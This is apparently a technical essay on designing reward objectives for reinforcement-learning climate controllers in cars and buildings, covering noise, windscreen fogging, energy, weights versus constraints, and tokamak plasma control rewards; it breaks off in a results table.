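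Under the same fan laws, air flow is proportional to fan speed, and the electricity the fan needs is proportional to the cube of the speed. The table applies these laws to the three higher fan speeds in the cabin study. The loudness column uses the rule of thumb that a sound seems about half as loud when its level drops by 10 dB.

| Vent flow (litres per second) | Sound level against full speed | Approximate loudness | Fan term in the 2017 reward | Fan electricity |
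|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 67 | −9 dB | 55% | 67% | 30% |
| 34 | −23 dB | 20% | 34% | 4% |

The fan term in the 2017 reward has roughly the right shape for a measure of loudness. It is far too small to have much effect, but a designer who wanted a quieter car could start by scaling it up.

The rule holds only while the air meets the same resistance, which in a car changes whenever a flap moves. It also doesn't account for resonances. Mathson shows a 24-inch-diameter fan with a noise peak at 1,500 revolutions a minute that none of the standard methods would have predicted. Small fans, including car blowers, need to be tested individually.

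Loudness is only one part of what makes a noise annoying. *Psychoacoustic assessment of synthetic sounds for electric vehicles* (2025) lists several other measures. Sharpness is the amount of high-frequency sound, and tonality is the strength of any whine or hum that stands out. Fluctuation strength measures slow rises and falls in loudness, up to 20 a second, and people are most sensitive to about four a second. According to *Advanced Acoustic Monitoring Using Psychoacoustic Heatmap Machine Learning Models*, the usual single-number noise ratings for air-conditioned rooms also don't capture the character of the sound.

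The fan term in the 2017 reward gives the same penalty to a fan that alternates between 34 and 100 litres per second as to one that runs steadily at 67, because their average flow is the same. The steady fan makes a constant rush of air, while the noise from the alternating fan changes by 23 dB every two seconds if the policy changes its speed at each step. These changes are too slow for fluctuation strength to capture fully, but Brusey and colleagues themselves warn that constant adjustment may distract people. Avoiding it requires a separate penalty on the change in speed from one step to the next.

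Tone needs its own term because it depends on the exact fan speed. A fan hums at its blade-pass frequency, which is the number of blades times the revolutions per second. Ten blades at 1,500 revolutions a minute give 250 Hz. In *Subjective Evaluation on the Annoyance of Environmental Noise Containing Low-Frequency Tonal Components*, Yonemura, Lee and Sakamoto (2021) asked listeners to rate broadband noise with and without added tones between 40 and 400 Hz. Adding a tone annoyed them as much as an extra 0 to 7 dB of noise would have, depending on the tone. By Mathson's rule, a fan gets 7 dB louder when it runs 38% faster. If a car's ducts resonate at one particular fan speed, that speed could therefore be more annoying than a slightly faster one, even though it is quieter by the fan law.

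There are formulas that combine these measures into one figure. *Automotive Sound Quality for EVs* (2025) gives a version of a well-known annoyance index that amounts to this, where $N$ now stands for loudness:

$$PA = N(1 + d), \qquad d^2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(d_S^2 + d_R^2 + d_F^2\right)$$

The distances $d_S$, $d_R$ and $d_F$ measure how far the sound's sharpness, roughness (rapid fluctuation) and fluctuation strength each lie from a threshold.

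As an objective, this index would have two flaws. It omits tonality, although the same paper names the tones from inverters and gears as a main concern in electric cars. It also squares the distance from each threshold, so a sound below a threshold counts as more annoying than one exactly at it. An engineer reading the index off a chart would easily allow for that, but a learner would optimise the formula as printed and might make a very smooth sound rougher to improve its score.

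Brusey and colleagues mention that fan noise reassures some users that the system is working on the problem. Someone who has just got into a very hot car may welcome noise that would irritate them twenty minutes later. A single penalty on noise can't express this. Brusey and colleagues suggest different reward functions for different types of user, which would help, though the designer would still need a way to tell which type is in the car.

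### Clear glass

Air can hold only so much water vapour, and less when it is cold. The dew point is the temperature at which air can hold no more water vapour than it already contains. When the inside of a window is colder than the dew point of the air next to it, water condenses on the glass and fogs it.

A sealed cabin fogs surprisingly fast. Let $V$ be the volume of the cabin, $w_0$ the water in each cubic metre of air at the start, $w_g$ the most that air at the temperature of the glass can hold, and $m$ the water the occupant gives off per hour. Fogging begins after

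$$t = \frac{V\,(w_g - w_0)}{m}$$

The cabin in the 2017 study holds 2.5 cubic metres. If it starts full of saturated outside air at 0 °C, each cubic metre contains about 4.85 grams of water. If the glass is at 5 °C, the air touching it can hold about 6.80 grams per cubic metre (both are standard physical values). The cabin air can then take up 1.95 × 2.5, or about 4.9 grams, before the glass fogs. One occupant who gives off 50 grams an hour, a round figure for a person at rest, adds that much in just under six minutes. At the 70 grams an hour per person that European test rules assume, it takes about four minutes.

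The example assumes that the air mixes perfectly, the seats absorb no water and the glass stays at 5 °C. Warming the air doesn't remove any water, so a heater would delay fogging only by warming the glass. Wet coats and more passengers would make the glass fog sooner.

To keep the glass clear indefinitely, outside air has to carry away 50 grams of water an hour. Each cubic metre removes 1.95 grams, so this takes about 26 cubic metres an hour, or 7 litres a second. At the lowest fan speed in the study, 1 litre per second, even a fully open flap delays the fog by less than half a minute. The lowest-energy setting that works is 34 litres per second with the flap half open, which brings in 17 litres of cold air every second. Warming that air from 0 to 24 °C takes about 490 W.

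The printed reward subtracts 0.016 points per step for those 490 W and adds nothing for clear glass. With everything else equal, the best-scoring policy in cold weather is therefore to recirculate the air, which also fogs the windows.

To include clarity, a designer could penalise a small gap between the temperature of the glass and the dew point. Measuring that gap takes a humidity sensor and a temperature sensor on the glass. The penalty would miss a cold corner away from the sensor, the side windows, and frost or dirt on the outside. A policy that can aim the vents could also score well by warming only the patch of glass around the sensor.

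The law instead measures clarity by how much of the windscreen a car can clear and how soon. The rules of the European Union (2025) take their definitions of the driver's view from a United Nations regulation on safety glass. The US federal standard is FMVSS 103. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2026), a proposal from the American road-safety agency NHTSA, lists the existing figures along with new ones.

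| Rule | Test temperature | Area that must be clear |
|---|---|---|
| EU, demisting | −3 °C | 90% of the driver's main view and 80% of a wider area within 10 minutes |
| EU, defrosting | −8 or −18 °C | 80% of the driver's main view in 20 minutes and 95% of the wider area in 40 |
| US, defrosting | −18 °C | 80% of the critical area in 20 minutes and 95% of the whole windscreen area in 40 |
| US, proposed in March 2026 | −18 °C, or up to 10 °C colder | 100% of the critical area and 80% of the whole windscreen area in 30 minutes |

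In the European demisting test, a steam generator inside the cold car puts out 70 grams of water an hour for each seat. After five minutes, one or two observers get in, and testers turn the steam down by 70 grams an hour for each of them. In a five-seat car, the generator puts out about 29 grams in the first five minutes, six times the amount that fogs the glass in the example above. BSI's *Passenger cars windscreen defrosting and demisting systems test method* explains that −3 °C was chosen because it is the lowest temperature at which mist normally forms.

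These tests demand a lot of the equipment. But under the European rules, testers set the controls as the manufacturer recommends, so a car can pass on its demist setting and still have an automatic mode that lets the glass fog. Passing is therefore weak evidence about a learned policy unless that policy runs during the test. A designer might well treat clear glass as a constraint rather than trade it against comfort.

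The NHTSA proposal would also exempt self-driving cars that have no manual controls, since the standard exists to let a driver see the road. In such a car, clear glass would be a convenience for passengers. A designer who copied an objective from an ordinary car to a driverless one, or the reverse, would give clarity the wrong weight, even with a perfect measure of it.

### Energy

The 2017 study measured energy as the amount of heat moved, but a driver is more likely to care about electricity or fuel use, or about the car's range.

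The electricity or fuel needed to supply heat depends on the equipment. An electric heater turns 1 kW of electricity into 1 kW of heat. A heat pump moves heat from outside instead of making it, and might deliver 3 kW for the same electricity in mild weather and much less in severe cold. A petrol car uses waste heat from the engine, which takes almost no extra fuel. The 2017 formula applies the same penalty to every kilowatt of heat, despite these differences. It also penalizes a kilowatt of cooling as much as a kilowatt of heating.

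Counting only the net heat hides some of the work as well. Cars often dry the air by cooling it until water condenses out and then warming it again. The two steps nearly cancel in a sum of heat added and removed, but both can use electricity. A learner with that sum in its objective could run the cooler and the heater against each other at almost no cost to its score. (The 2017 simulator has no separate cooler and heater, so its policy could not do this.)

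The fan term in the reward adds another distortion, because it grows in proportion to the air flow. If a fan really drew 200 W at full speed, then by the cube law in the table above it would draw about 8 W at 34 litres per second, but the reward counts it as 68 W. This error pushes the policy towards the lowest fan speed, which reduces noise but makes it harder to keep the windscreen clear.

The range lost to climate control also depends on driving speed. An electric car with a 60 kWh battery that uses 15 kWh per 100 km can go 400 km with the climate system off. Adding a steady electrical load of 1 kW cuts the range to 375 km at 100 km/h, a loss of 6%, and to about 327 km in town at 30 km/h, a loss of 18%, because the load runs for more than three times as long per kilometre. A policy that minimises average power does not account for this difference, so it would save too little energy in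 slow traffic or too much on the motorway. Brusey and colleagues cite a report from 2000 that air conditioning cuts the fuel economy of fuel-efficient cars by about half, which suggests that the loss also depends heavily on the car.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two controllers. In the study by Zaregarizi and Yavari, one learned policy used 3% more electricity than the rule-based controller and cost 11% more to run, but its daily peak demand was 4% lower. The designer of an objective with an "energy" term has to choose one of these quantities or give each its own weight.

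### Aims missing from the objective

The 2017 reward gives the same score to two policies that keep a car equally comfortable on the same power, even if one keeps the windows clear and the other lets them fog. Leaving an aim out of the reward amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If letting the windows fog saves even a few watts, that policy scores higher, however much the driver needs to see and however little power it would have taken to clear the glass.

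Leaving an aim out of the objective does no harm as long as pursuing the included aims happens to achieve it too. When a car has been standing in the sun, the outside air is cooler than the cabin, so an energy-saving policy will let in fresh air, which also clears out stale air. Once the cabin is cooler than the outside air, the same policy can save energy by closing the flap. A designer who tested the policy only on hot parked cars would see good ventilation and might conclude that the objective accounted for it.

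Hand-written rules can also miss an aim, but an engineer often accounts for concerns that the rules never state. In the MathWorks rules, the airflow levels that the engineer chose reflect a concern about carbon dioxide. The 2017 learner did not start from such numbers. Its simulator doesn't model carbon dioxide and its reward has no term for it, so on a cold day nothing in the objective stops the policy from closing the recirculation flap and leaving it closed for the whole drive.

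## Weights and limits

The designer has to choose weights for the aims that the objective includes. The second premise of the argument was that these weights can express priorities. The sweep of weights in the cabin study partly supports this, but a designer who knows exactly what a weight means may still be unable to predict how cold the passengers will be.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose a controller should minimise

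$$D + wE$$

where $D$ is discomfort in degree-hours (one degree outside the comfort range for one hour counts as 1) and $E$ is energy in kilowatt-hours. Adding the two makes sense only if they have the same unit, so $w$ is in degree-hours per kilowatt-hour. With a weight of 2, saving one kilowatt-hour is worth 2 degree-hours of discomfort. The best policy keeps saving energy until the next kilowatt-hour would cost more discomfort than that.

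How much discomfort this leaves depends on the machine. Suppose that on a winter day discomfort grows with the square of the distance $x$ below the target temperature, and that the weight makes 20 W of heating as costly as one squared degree. If the cabin loses $k$ watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, letting it sit $x$ degrees below the target saves $kx$ watts. The policy then minimises

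$$x^2 - \frac{kx}{20}$$

which is lowest at $x = k/40$. The shell of the 2017 cabin loses about 23 W per degree, so with fully recirculated air the policy settles 0.6 °C below the target. Bringing in 17 litres of outside air a second raises the loss to about 43 W per degree, and the same weight now leaves the cabin 1.1 °C below the target.

*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) makes the same objection to weights in heating control. The same weight can lead to different amounts of discomfort depending on the weather, building and heating system, so residents can't use it to say in advance how much discomfort they will accept.

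Rescaling a term also changes its effective weight, even if nobody edits the weight itself. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every deviation by 1.8 and every squared deviation by 3.24, so comfort counts for more. Changing the step length can have a similar effect. If the reward subtracts 1 for each uncomfortable step and a fixed amount for each watt-hour used, lengthening the step from 2 to 10 seconds makes energy count five times as much relative to discomfort, because each step uses five times the energy for the same discomfort penalty. A mix-up of this kind may explain the mismatched rewards in the cabin study.

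### Putting the terms on a common scale

Some recent benchmarks try to make one weight mean the same thing in many buildings. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, generated 6,000 simulated buildings, from houses to medium-sized offices, and used the reward

$$r = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\left(T_z - T_z^{\text{target}}\right)^2 - w_E\,\frac{E}{\tau_E}$$

where $Z$ is the number of zones and $\tau_E$ is the average energy that a hand-written controller uses in the same type of building and climate. A policy that uses as much energy as the hand-written controller therefore loses exactly $w_E$ points per step.

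The paper describes $w_E$ as the number of degrees of deviation equivalent to this much energy. But the formula squares the deviation, so the weight is in squared degrees. A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a steady deviation of 0.7 °C, and a weight of 5 to one of 2.2 °C.

Taboga and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 in two kinds of office. In both, energy use fell as the weight rose. Temperatures barely changed in the medium office, but in the small office the policies trained with high weights switched off the heating and cooling. The benchmark's standard tasks use 0.5 because no policy trained at that weight switched them off in any test building, in summer or winter.

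Dividing by a baseline also involves a value judgement. If the hand-written controller uses half as much energy in one building as in another, each kilowatt-hour per square metre is penalised twice as heavily there. A designer who cares about the electricity bill or emissions would want the penalty to be the same in both.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, studied a simulated Californian office with a reward that puts every term on a scale of 0 to 1. Comfort has a weight of 0.2, and energy cost and carbon emissions have 0.4 each. Cost and emissions move almost together. One learned policy cut cost by 9.9% and emissions by 10.5%. Energy use therefore has an effective weight of about 0.8, which is easy to miss because the reward lists cost and emissions as separate aims.

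Scaling a term from 0 to 1 also doesn't guarantee that a policy can change it much. The system in this office never switches off completely. On the mild July day that Li and Zhang simulated, running everything at its lowest setting cost \$35.51, compared with \$41.27 for the building's ordinary schedule, and kept every occupied room within its comfort range. Because the cheapest policy required no trade-off between cost and comfort, a designer couldn't use a day like this to test whether the weights were right.

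### Compromises that no weight selects

Even a designer who knows the exact result of every policy may find that no weight selects the preferred one. Suppose a car has three possible policies. Policy A has a discomfort of 0 and an energy use of 10, policy B has 10 and 0, and policy C has 6 and 6. Neither A nor B beats C on both aims, and many people would choose C. The weighted sum $D + wE$ scores them as follows, with lower scores better:

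| Weight on energy | A (0, 10) | B (10, 0) | C (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **5** | 10 | 9 |
| 1 | **10** | **10** | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | **10** | 18 |

C beats A only if $w$ is above 1.5 and beats B only if $w$ is below 0.67. No weight meets both conditions, so none selects C.

On a graph of discomfort against energy, points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weight. C lies beyond the line from A to B, as seen from the corner where discomfort and energy use are both low, so either A or B scores better than C whatever the weight. A designer who swept the weight would see the policy jump from full comfort to no energy use as $w$ passed 1, and might conclude that no intermediate policy existed.

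Fixed power use can produce gaps like this. If a pump draws the same power whenever a heater is on, running the heater at half output saves less than half the energy.

One reply is that the car can alternate between policies. If it uses A on half its trips and B on the other half, it averages 5 on each aim, which beats C on both. Mixtures of A and B can reach any point on the line between them, so any compromise that falls short of that line is worse than some mixture.

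The reply works for averages, but the weight still doesn't determine the mixture. At $w = 1$, policy A, policy B and every mixture of them score 10, so maximizing the score won't necessarily produce an even split.

Passengers also probably don't care about the average. The average is usually the right figure for energy, because the energy drawn from a battery adds up over a trip. But alternating would give passengers a discomfort of 10 on every second trip. If discomfort feels as bad as its square, alternating gives an average of 50, compared with 36 for C. Switching every minute might help, because the air and seats would smooth out the changes, but the discomfort would then no longer be the average of the two original figures, and someone would have to measure it again.

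Averaging across people raises a similar problem. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained policies for eight zones of a simulated housing site in Morocco. Their reward adds up how far each zone is outside 20 to 26 °C. Under one policy, the median zone accumulated 4,513 degree-hours of discomfort over a year, and one small zone accumulated 10,713, an average of 1.2 °C outside the range. Up to eight people occupied that zone, more than any other, but the reward weights zones equally regardless of occupancy, so their discomfort had no more weight than that of three people elsewhere.

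### The discount factor is a hidden weight

Heating a cold car uses energy now and provides comfort later. The discount factor reduces the value of the later comfort, so it affects the trade-off as much as the weight on energy does.

The cabin study multiplies the weight of future comfort by 0.99 for each two-second step of delay, so comfort ten minutes away counts for $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of its immediate value. At the study's stated rate, a percentage point of comfort now is worth 300 W of present heating, while the same gain ten minutes later is worth only about 15 W.

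The effect of the discount factor depends on the length of the step. With steps of 10 seconds, a factor of 0.99 would give comfort ten minutes from now 55% of the weight of comfort now. To keep the original priorities after changing the step from 2 to 10 seconds, an engineer would have to change the factor to $0.99^5$, or about 0.951.

Li and Zhang found that the simulator they tested applies a discount factor of 0.9 to each five-minute step, which its users had probably not intended. The learning program multiplies this by its own factor of 0.99. The product, 0.891, shortens the effective planning horizon (the sum of the discount weights, counted in steps) from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes.

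With the standard weights, removing the extra factor raised the daily cost only slightly, from \$37.18 to \$37.41. With the weight on comfort doubled to 0.4, the longer horizon led the policy to heat the building in advance, and the cost rose to \$38.49. A designer who had tuned the comfort weight under the short horizon would have had to retune it.

### Stating a limit instead

A weight sets the price of discomfort and leaves the amount open. A limit sets the amount and leaves the price open. In its simplest form, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that uses the least energy among those whose discomfort stays within $d$:

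$$\min_{\pi} E(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le d$$

When both quantities are expected totals over time, researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. A common way to solve it is to put a weight on discomfort after all and let the program adjust it. The program minimises

$$E(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(D(\pi) - d\big)$$

and after each round of learning updates the weight $\lambda$, known as the Lagrange multiplier:

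$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(D(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. $\lambda$ rises while the policy is too uncomfortable, which increases the penalty on discomfort, and falls when the policy is more comfortable than it needs to be.

Suppose the limit on discomfort for the three policies above is 5. With $\lambda$ at zero, B is best because it uses no energy, but its discomfort exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, A becomes better than B. A's discomfort is zero, so $\lambda$ falls again. The multiplier ends up fluctuating around 1 while the policy switches between A and B. The average discomfort over training is about 5, as required, but the policy the engineer saves at the end is either A or B.

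This method never finds C, because it still compares weighted sums. To get C, the designer has to apply the limit to each trip. Capping each trip's discomfort at 6 excludes B and any alternation that includes it. Of the two remaining policies, C uses less energy.

Shi and Jones worked with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a stated objective over a forecast and applies only the first step of the plan. Engineers usually let an MPC controller exceed its limits but add a penalty for doing so, because otherwise it would have no plan when the limits are impossible to meet. If exceeding a limit by one degree saves at most 300 W, a constant penalty of more than 300 W per degree keeps the plan within the limit whenever that is possible. Engineers call this an exact penalty.

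A squared penalty $\rho s^2$ on a violation of $s$ degrees, by contrast, is almost zero for the first hundredth of a degree. If each degree of violation lowers the rest of the objective by $b$, the best plan therefore always exceeds the limit by $b/(2\rho)$.

Shi and Jones let the user set a budget in kelvin-hours, which are the same as degree-hours. The controller keeps a running account

$$\eta_t = K\sum_{j=1}^{t}(\alpha - v_j)$$

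where $\alpha$ is the violation allowed per step, $v_j$ is the violation measured in step $j$, and $K$ is a fixed gain. If the account builds up a surplus, the controller widens the temperature range it aims for, by up to 1 °C in the simulations. If the account is overdrawn, it aims for a slightly narrower range than the stated one.

In a simulated house, a discomfort budget of 0.020 kelvin-hours per 15-minute step (an average of 0.08 °C outside the range) produced 0.0198, and a budget of 0.050 produced 0.0496. Three other prediction models gave nearly the same results. The largest miss occurred with noisy sensors and poor forecasts, when a budget of 0.050 produced 0.043, which was more comfort than the user had asked for. An ordinary weighted controller could also end near 0.020 and used slightly less energy than the budget controller, but it needed a weight that the engineers had found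 by trial, and it went well over that average early in the run.

Shi and Jones also tested three budgets in an occupied Swiss house, for six days each, and violations stayed close to or below the budget every time. The residents had helped to shape the limit, because their feedback was used in setting how the controller computed the felt temperature and how far that temperature could fall on sunny days. A kelvin-hour budget still counts six hours at one degree too cold the same as one hour at six degrees too cold, so it has part of the same problem as an average.

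### Twelve weights in one house

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of weights with limits. It tests MPC and two learning methods, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), on the same heating task in a simulated house in Brussels. Both learning methods train one neural network to choose actions and at least one other to estimate future reward.

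The house has 192 square metres of floor space, underfloor heating supplied by a heat pump, and no cooling. The controller sets the heat pump's output every 15 minutes. The comfort range centres on 22.5 °C. Its width varies between tests, and it is narrower when the family is at home.

The objective adds electricity use to $w$ times the number of degrees outside the range. One unit of electricity use is 0.5 kWh per square metre per day, or 4 kW in this house, so at a weight of 1, one degree outside the range counts the same as 4 kW. The study used twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, or 80 W to 8 kW per degree. It tuned the learners' technical settings separately for every weight, with 128 trials each, and trained each final configuration five times, so a poor result is less likely to reflect careless tuning.

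At the lowest weights, the best policy was not to heat at all. Over two weeks this produced 2,390 kelvin-hours of violation, an average of about 7 °C outside the range. Heating the house properly avoided nearly all of that violation and took about 415 kWh, or about 0.17 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided. A weight well below 170 W per degree therefore favors leaving the house cold.

MPC still left the house unheated at a weight of 0.07, or 280 W per degree, although heating would have scored better over the two weeks. Its objective covers only the next 24 hours and excludes the value of heat left in the house after that, so the horizon acts as an implicit weight, much as a discount factor does.

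The weight had most of its effect between about 0.05 and 0.4. Raising it further, from 0.375 to 2, increased the learners' energy use by 5% and 9% and cut their violations by a factor of about seven. The same change increased MPC's energy use by 3% and cut its violations by a little more than half.

These results also test whether the weight acts as an exchange rate between energy and comfort. Between the two highest weights, a good controller should use between 5.3 and 8 kWh to avoid one more kelvin-hour. The highest value that Liebeskind and colleagues measured between neighbouring weights was 6.5 kWh, which fits. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, the controllers used 0.08 to 0.6 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided, although the weights allowed roughly 0.2 to 1.6. At some of these weights, the controllers missed comfort gains that were worth the energy under their own objective. Short horizons may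 again be part of the reason.

The study then replaced the weights with "hard" limits. MPC used an exact penalty with a weight of 1,000. The two learners used a Lagrange multiplier capped at 100, with zero violation allowed. The table gives averages over three two-week tests outside summer.

| Controller | Price of one degree | Electricity (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback controller | – | 2.50 | 59.1 |
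| MPC, weight 2 | 8 kW | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 8 kW | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 8 kW | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard limit | 4,000 kW | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, hard limit | up to 400 kW | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, hard limit | up to 400 kW | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 400 kW | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 400 kW | 2.83 | 5.2 |

At a weight of 2, the three methods differed by only about 2% in energy use. Replacing that weight with a hard limit raised energy use by 7% for MPC, 30% for DDPG and 33% for SAC. The designer's choice between a weight and a limit thus affected energy use much more than the choice of algorithm.

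Every controller with a hard limit broke it, but none could have achieved zero violation, because some tests began with the house already outside its range and a house without cooling can't always stay below an upper limit. Violation is never negative, so with an allowance of zero the learners' multiplier could only rise. Because some violation was unavoidable, the multiplier reached its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. In practice, the hard limit was therefore a weight of 100, a value someone had chosen as a technical setting.

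Learners with a fixed weight of 100 from the start broke the limits less than those with the multiplier, but used more energy. Liebeskind and colleagues note that a small positive allowance would have let the multiplier settle, but also changed the requirement.

Getting close to zero violation took a lot of energy. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard limit used an extra 13 kWh for each kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 kWh with SAC and 75 kWh with DDPG. Few households would use that much energy to be one degree warmer for an hour, but a designer who asks for a hard limit never sees how much it takes.

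The study covers one house in one climate, with perfect weather forecasts, so the close agreement between methods may not hold under other conditions. Ziadi and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, with the same reward formula and got very different results. PPO used 2.4% less energy than a rule-based controller and left at least one zone outside the comfort range 15.4% of the time. SAC used 27.6% less energy than the rule-based controller and left at least one zone outside the range 37.8% of the time. If both had been given the same weights and found the best policy for them, they should have achieved the same score. In work like this, the learning method can shift the balance between comfort and energy as much as deliberately changing the weights would.

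### A truck that lowers its own target

The reward for Abukar's electric truck adds a comfort term and an energy term, each with its own weight. Abukar chose the weights by experiment and does not report their values, so readers can judge their effect only from the results.

Most of the compromise comes from the comfort part, which measures the distance from a target that moves. The target differs from the driver's chosen temperature by

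$$\delta = \frac{\delta_0}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $\rho$ is the energy available divided by the energy the trip needs, and $\delta_0$ is the largest offset. With plenty of charge, $\delta$ is close to zero. As charge runs short, the offset grows and the policy no longer loses comfort points for a cold cabin. The printed formula adds the offset to the chosen temperature, which with a positive $\delta_0$ would make the cabin warmer. The plots show it getting colder.

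In a simulated warm-up with the battery at 90%, the policy reached the chosen temperature and held it. With the battery at 20%, the cabin settled 5 °C lower and climate control used 30% less energy. The largest offset, 6 °C, cut energy use by 40% once the temperature was steady.

Abukar puts climate control at 14 to 18% of a battery vehicle's energy use, so a 40% saving there cuts the total by about 6 to 7%. Since the cabin is six degrees colder, that is roughly 1% per degree. Drivers could judge that trade for themselves, and some would surely rather stop to charge. But the reward does not include this figure, and Abukar leaves it to future work to determine how many kilowatts a degree is worth.

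The rate would also change with the weather. If heat from the sun and the driver is ignored, lowering the cabin temperature by 6 °C cuts heat loss by 27% when the cabin starts 22 °C warmer than the outside air, but by only 14% when it starts 42 °C warmer. The formula for the offset accounts for this only through the estimate of the energy the trip needs.

### Limits outside the learner

A limit that must always hold is safer outside the learned policy, in a part of the system that the policy can't override. Brusey and colleagues designed their policy to run on top of the car's existing low-level controllers, partly to keep any safety mechanisms those controllers contain. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues explain that a learner in a building's control system can tune an existing feedback loop, replace it, or choose its set-points. When the learner chooses the set-points, the existing loop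 keeps running.

Ventilation suits this approach. The hand-written controllers that Taboga and colleagues use as a baseline never let the air flow fall below a set minimum, whatever the temperature. An engineer can impose a similar minimum on a learner by removing the settings that fall below it. In the example of a fogging windscreen, the cabin needed 7 litres of outside air a second. Of the 60 settings in the cabin study, 30 provide at least that much: the three higher fan speeds, each with the flap half or fully open, at any of the five vent temperatures. A policy limited to these 30 always supplies at least 7 litres a second, even when supplying less would save energy.

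The learner should train with the same restriction. If it trains with all 60 settings and a separate program blocks half of them in the car, its estimates will be based on actions that never happen. The designer should also leave a margin, because a policy that saves energy by ventilating less will tend to stay exactly at the minimum, where a small sensor error is enough to push ventilation below it.

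This works well for fresh air because the controller sets the flow directly. Cabin temperature can't be limited in the same way, since a parked car may already be colder than 20 °C when the driver gets in. Ziadi and colleagues instead tried to prove that a trained policy would keep every zone between 20 and 26 °C. To get a policy that passed, they retrained it with weights of 0.01 on energy and 0.99 on comfort, so meeting the limit left very little room for saving energy.

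### Weights and limits for the four cabin aims

Energy use can be handled well with a weight in the objective, because a kilowatt-hour matters roughly the same amount at any point in a trip, savings add up, and designers can express the weight in terms of range. The exception is a trip that the battery can barely complete. The energy left for climate control then has a real limit, and a designer could state that limit directly and have the policy maximize comfort within it.

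Noise is also mostly better handled with a weight than a limit. A slightly louder fan is a small nuisance that ends when the fan slows down, and many people will accept it for a few minutes to cool a hot car. Drivers differ in how much noise they tolerate, so the weight could be a setting. If someone wants quiet for a phone call, the car can cap the fan speed exactly because it controls the fan directly.

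Keeping the windscreen clear is better treated as a limit than as a weighted term in the objective. Under any finite penalty for fogging, a policy can let the glass fog if that gains enough comfort or saves enough energy. A limit on average fogging would be no better, because a windscreen that is clear 95% of the time can still be fogged when a child steps into the road. The legal demisting test already specifies an area of glass and a time to clear it. The controller could enforce a minimum flow of outside air and switch to a demist mode when the glass nears the dew point, so that the learned policy does not control demisting. A weight would be enough in a car without a driver, since nobody needs to see through the windscreen to drive it.

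Comfort needs both a weight and a limit. Within the range that passengers find tolerable, a weight can trade temperature against energy and noise. Outside that range, a limit makes more sense. A strict limit would fail as it did in the Brussels house, because a car that has stood in the sun starts far outside any comfort range. A budget of degree-minutes for each trip, larger when the car starts very hot or cold, would give the policy a limit it can meet.

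## Writing an objective that a learner can use

After setting every weight and limit, a designer still needs a learner that can find a good policy under those settings. Brusey and colleagues assume that the designer describes the result and the learner works out how to achieve it. Engineers who control fusion plasma have made the same claim, and their experiments test it more directly than the cabin study does.

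### Plasma control with a stated goal

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Traditionally, engineers calculate the coil currents for an experiment in advance, write a program that estimates the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, and add a feedback loop for each quantity they want to control. In 2022 Degrave and colleagues replaced these stages with one learned policy on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a shift from "how" to achieve a goal towards "what" the goal should be.

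The policy receives 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. It learns in a simulator, which computes the reward only during training. The reward can therefore depend on quantities that no sensor on the machine measures directly, such as the exact outline of the plasma. Similarly, the reward in the cabin study depends on the equivalent temperature, which that study's policy never receives. A feedback loop, by contrast, needs a measurement or estimate of whatever it controls.

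Tracey and colleagues kept this approach and experimented with the reward. For each aim, the designer picks two reference values for the error, called "good" and "bad". An error at the good value or below scores 1, and an error at the bad value scores 0.1. With $x$ for the error, $g$ for good and $b$ for bad, the score is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(x-g)/(b-g)}}\right)$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the two ends swapped. This version matches the paper's description.)

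The default values for the plasma's shape were 0.005 and 0.05, evidently in metres. A stricter version used 0 and 0.025. The table shows how the two versions score the same errors.

| Error | Default (0.5 and 5 cm) | Strict (0 and 2.5 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

The default version does not reward reducing an error below 0.5 cm. The strict version does, but its score is so close to zero at large errors that a learner starting far from the goal gets almost no signal of whether it is improving.

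### The same strict reward in two tasks

The simpler task was to hold the plasma in its existing shape. The mean shape error was 0.567 cm with the default reward, close to the error below which the score stops rising, and 0.201 cm with the strict reward. If each mean is scored as a single error, that improvement adds only 0.02 points under the default reward but 0.20 under the strict one, so the strict reward gave the learner a much stronger incentive to be precise.

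The harder task was to form a "snowflake". This shape needs two X-points, which are places where the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section drops to zero. The policy has to create the X-points apart from each other and then bring them together. Tracey and colleagues tried four ways of training for this task and averaged the results of five simulated runs for each.

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
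|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 0.669 | 1.122 | 0.848 |
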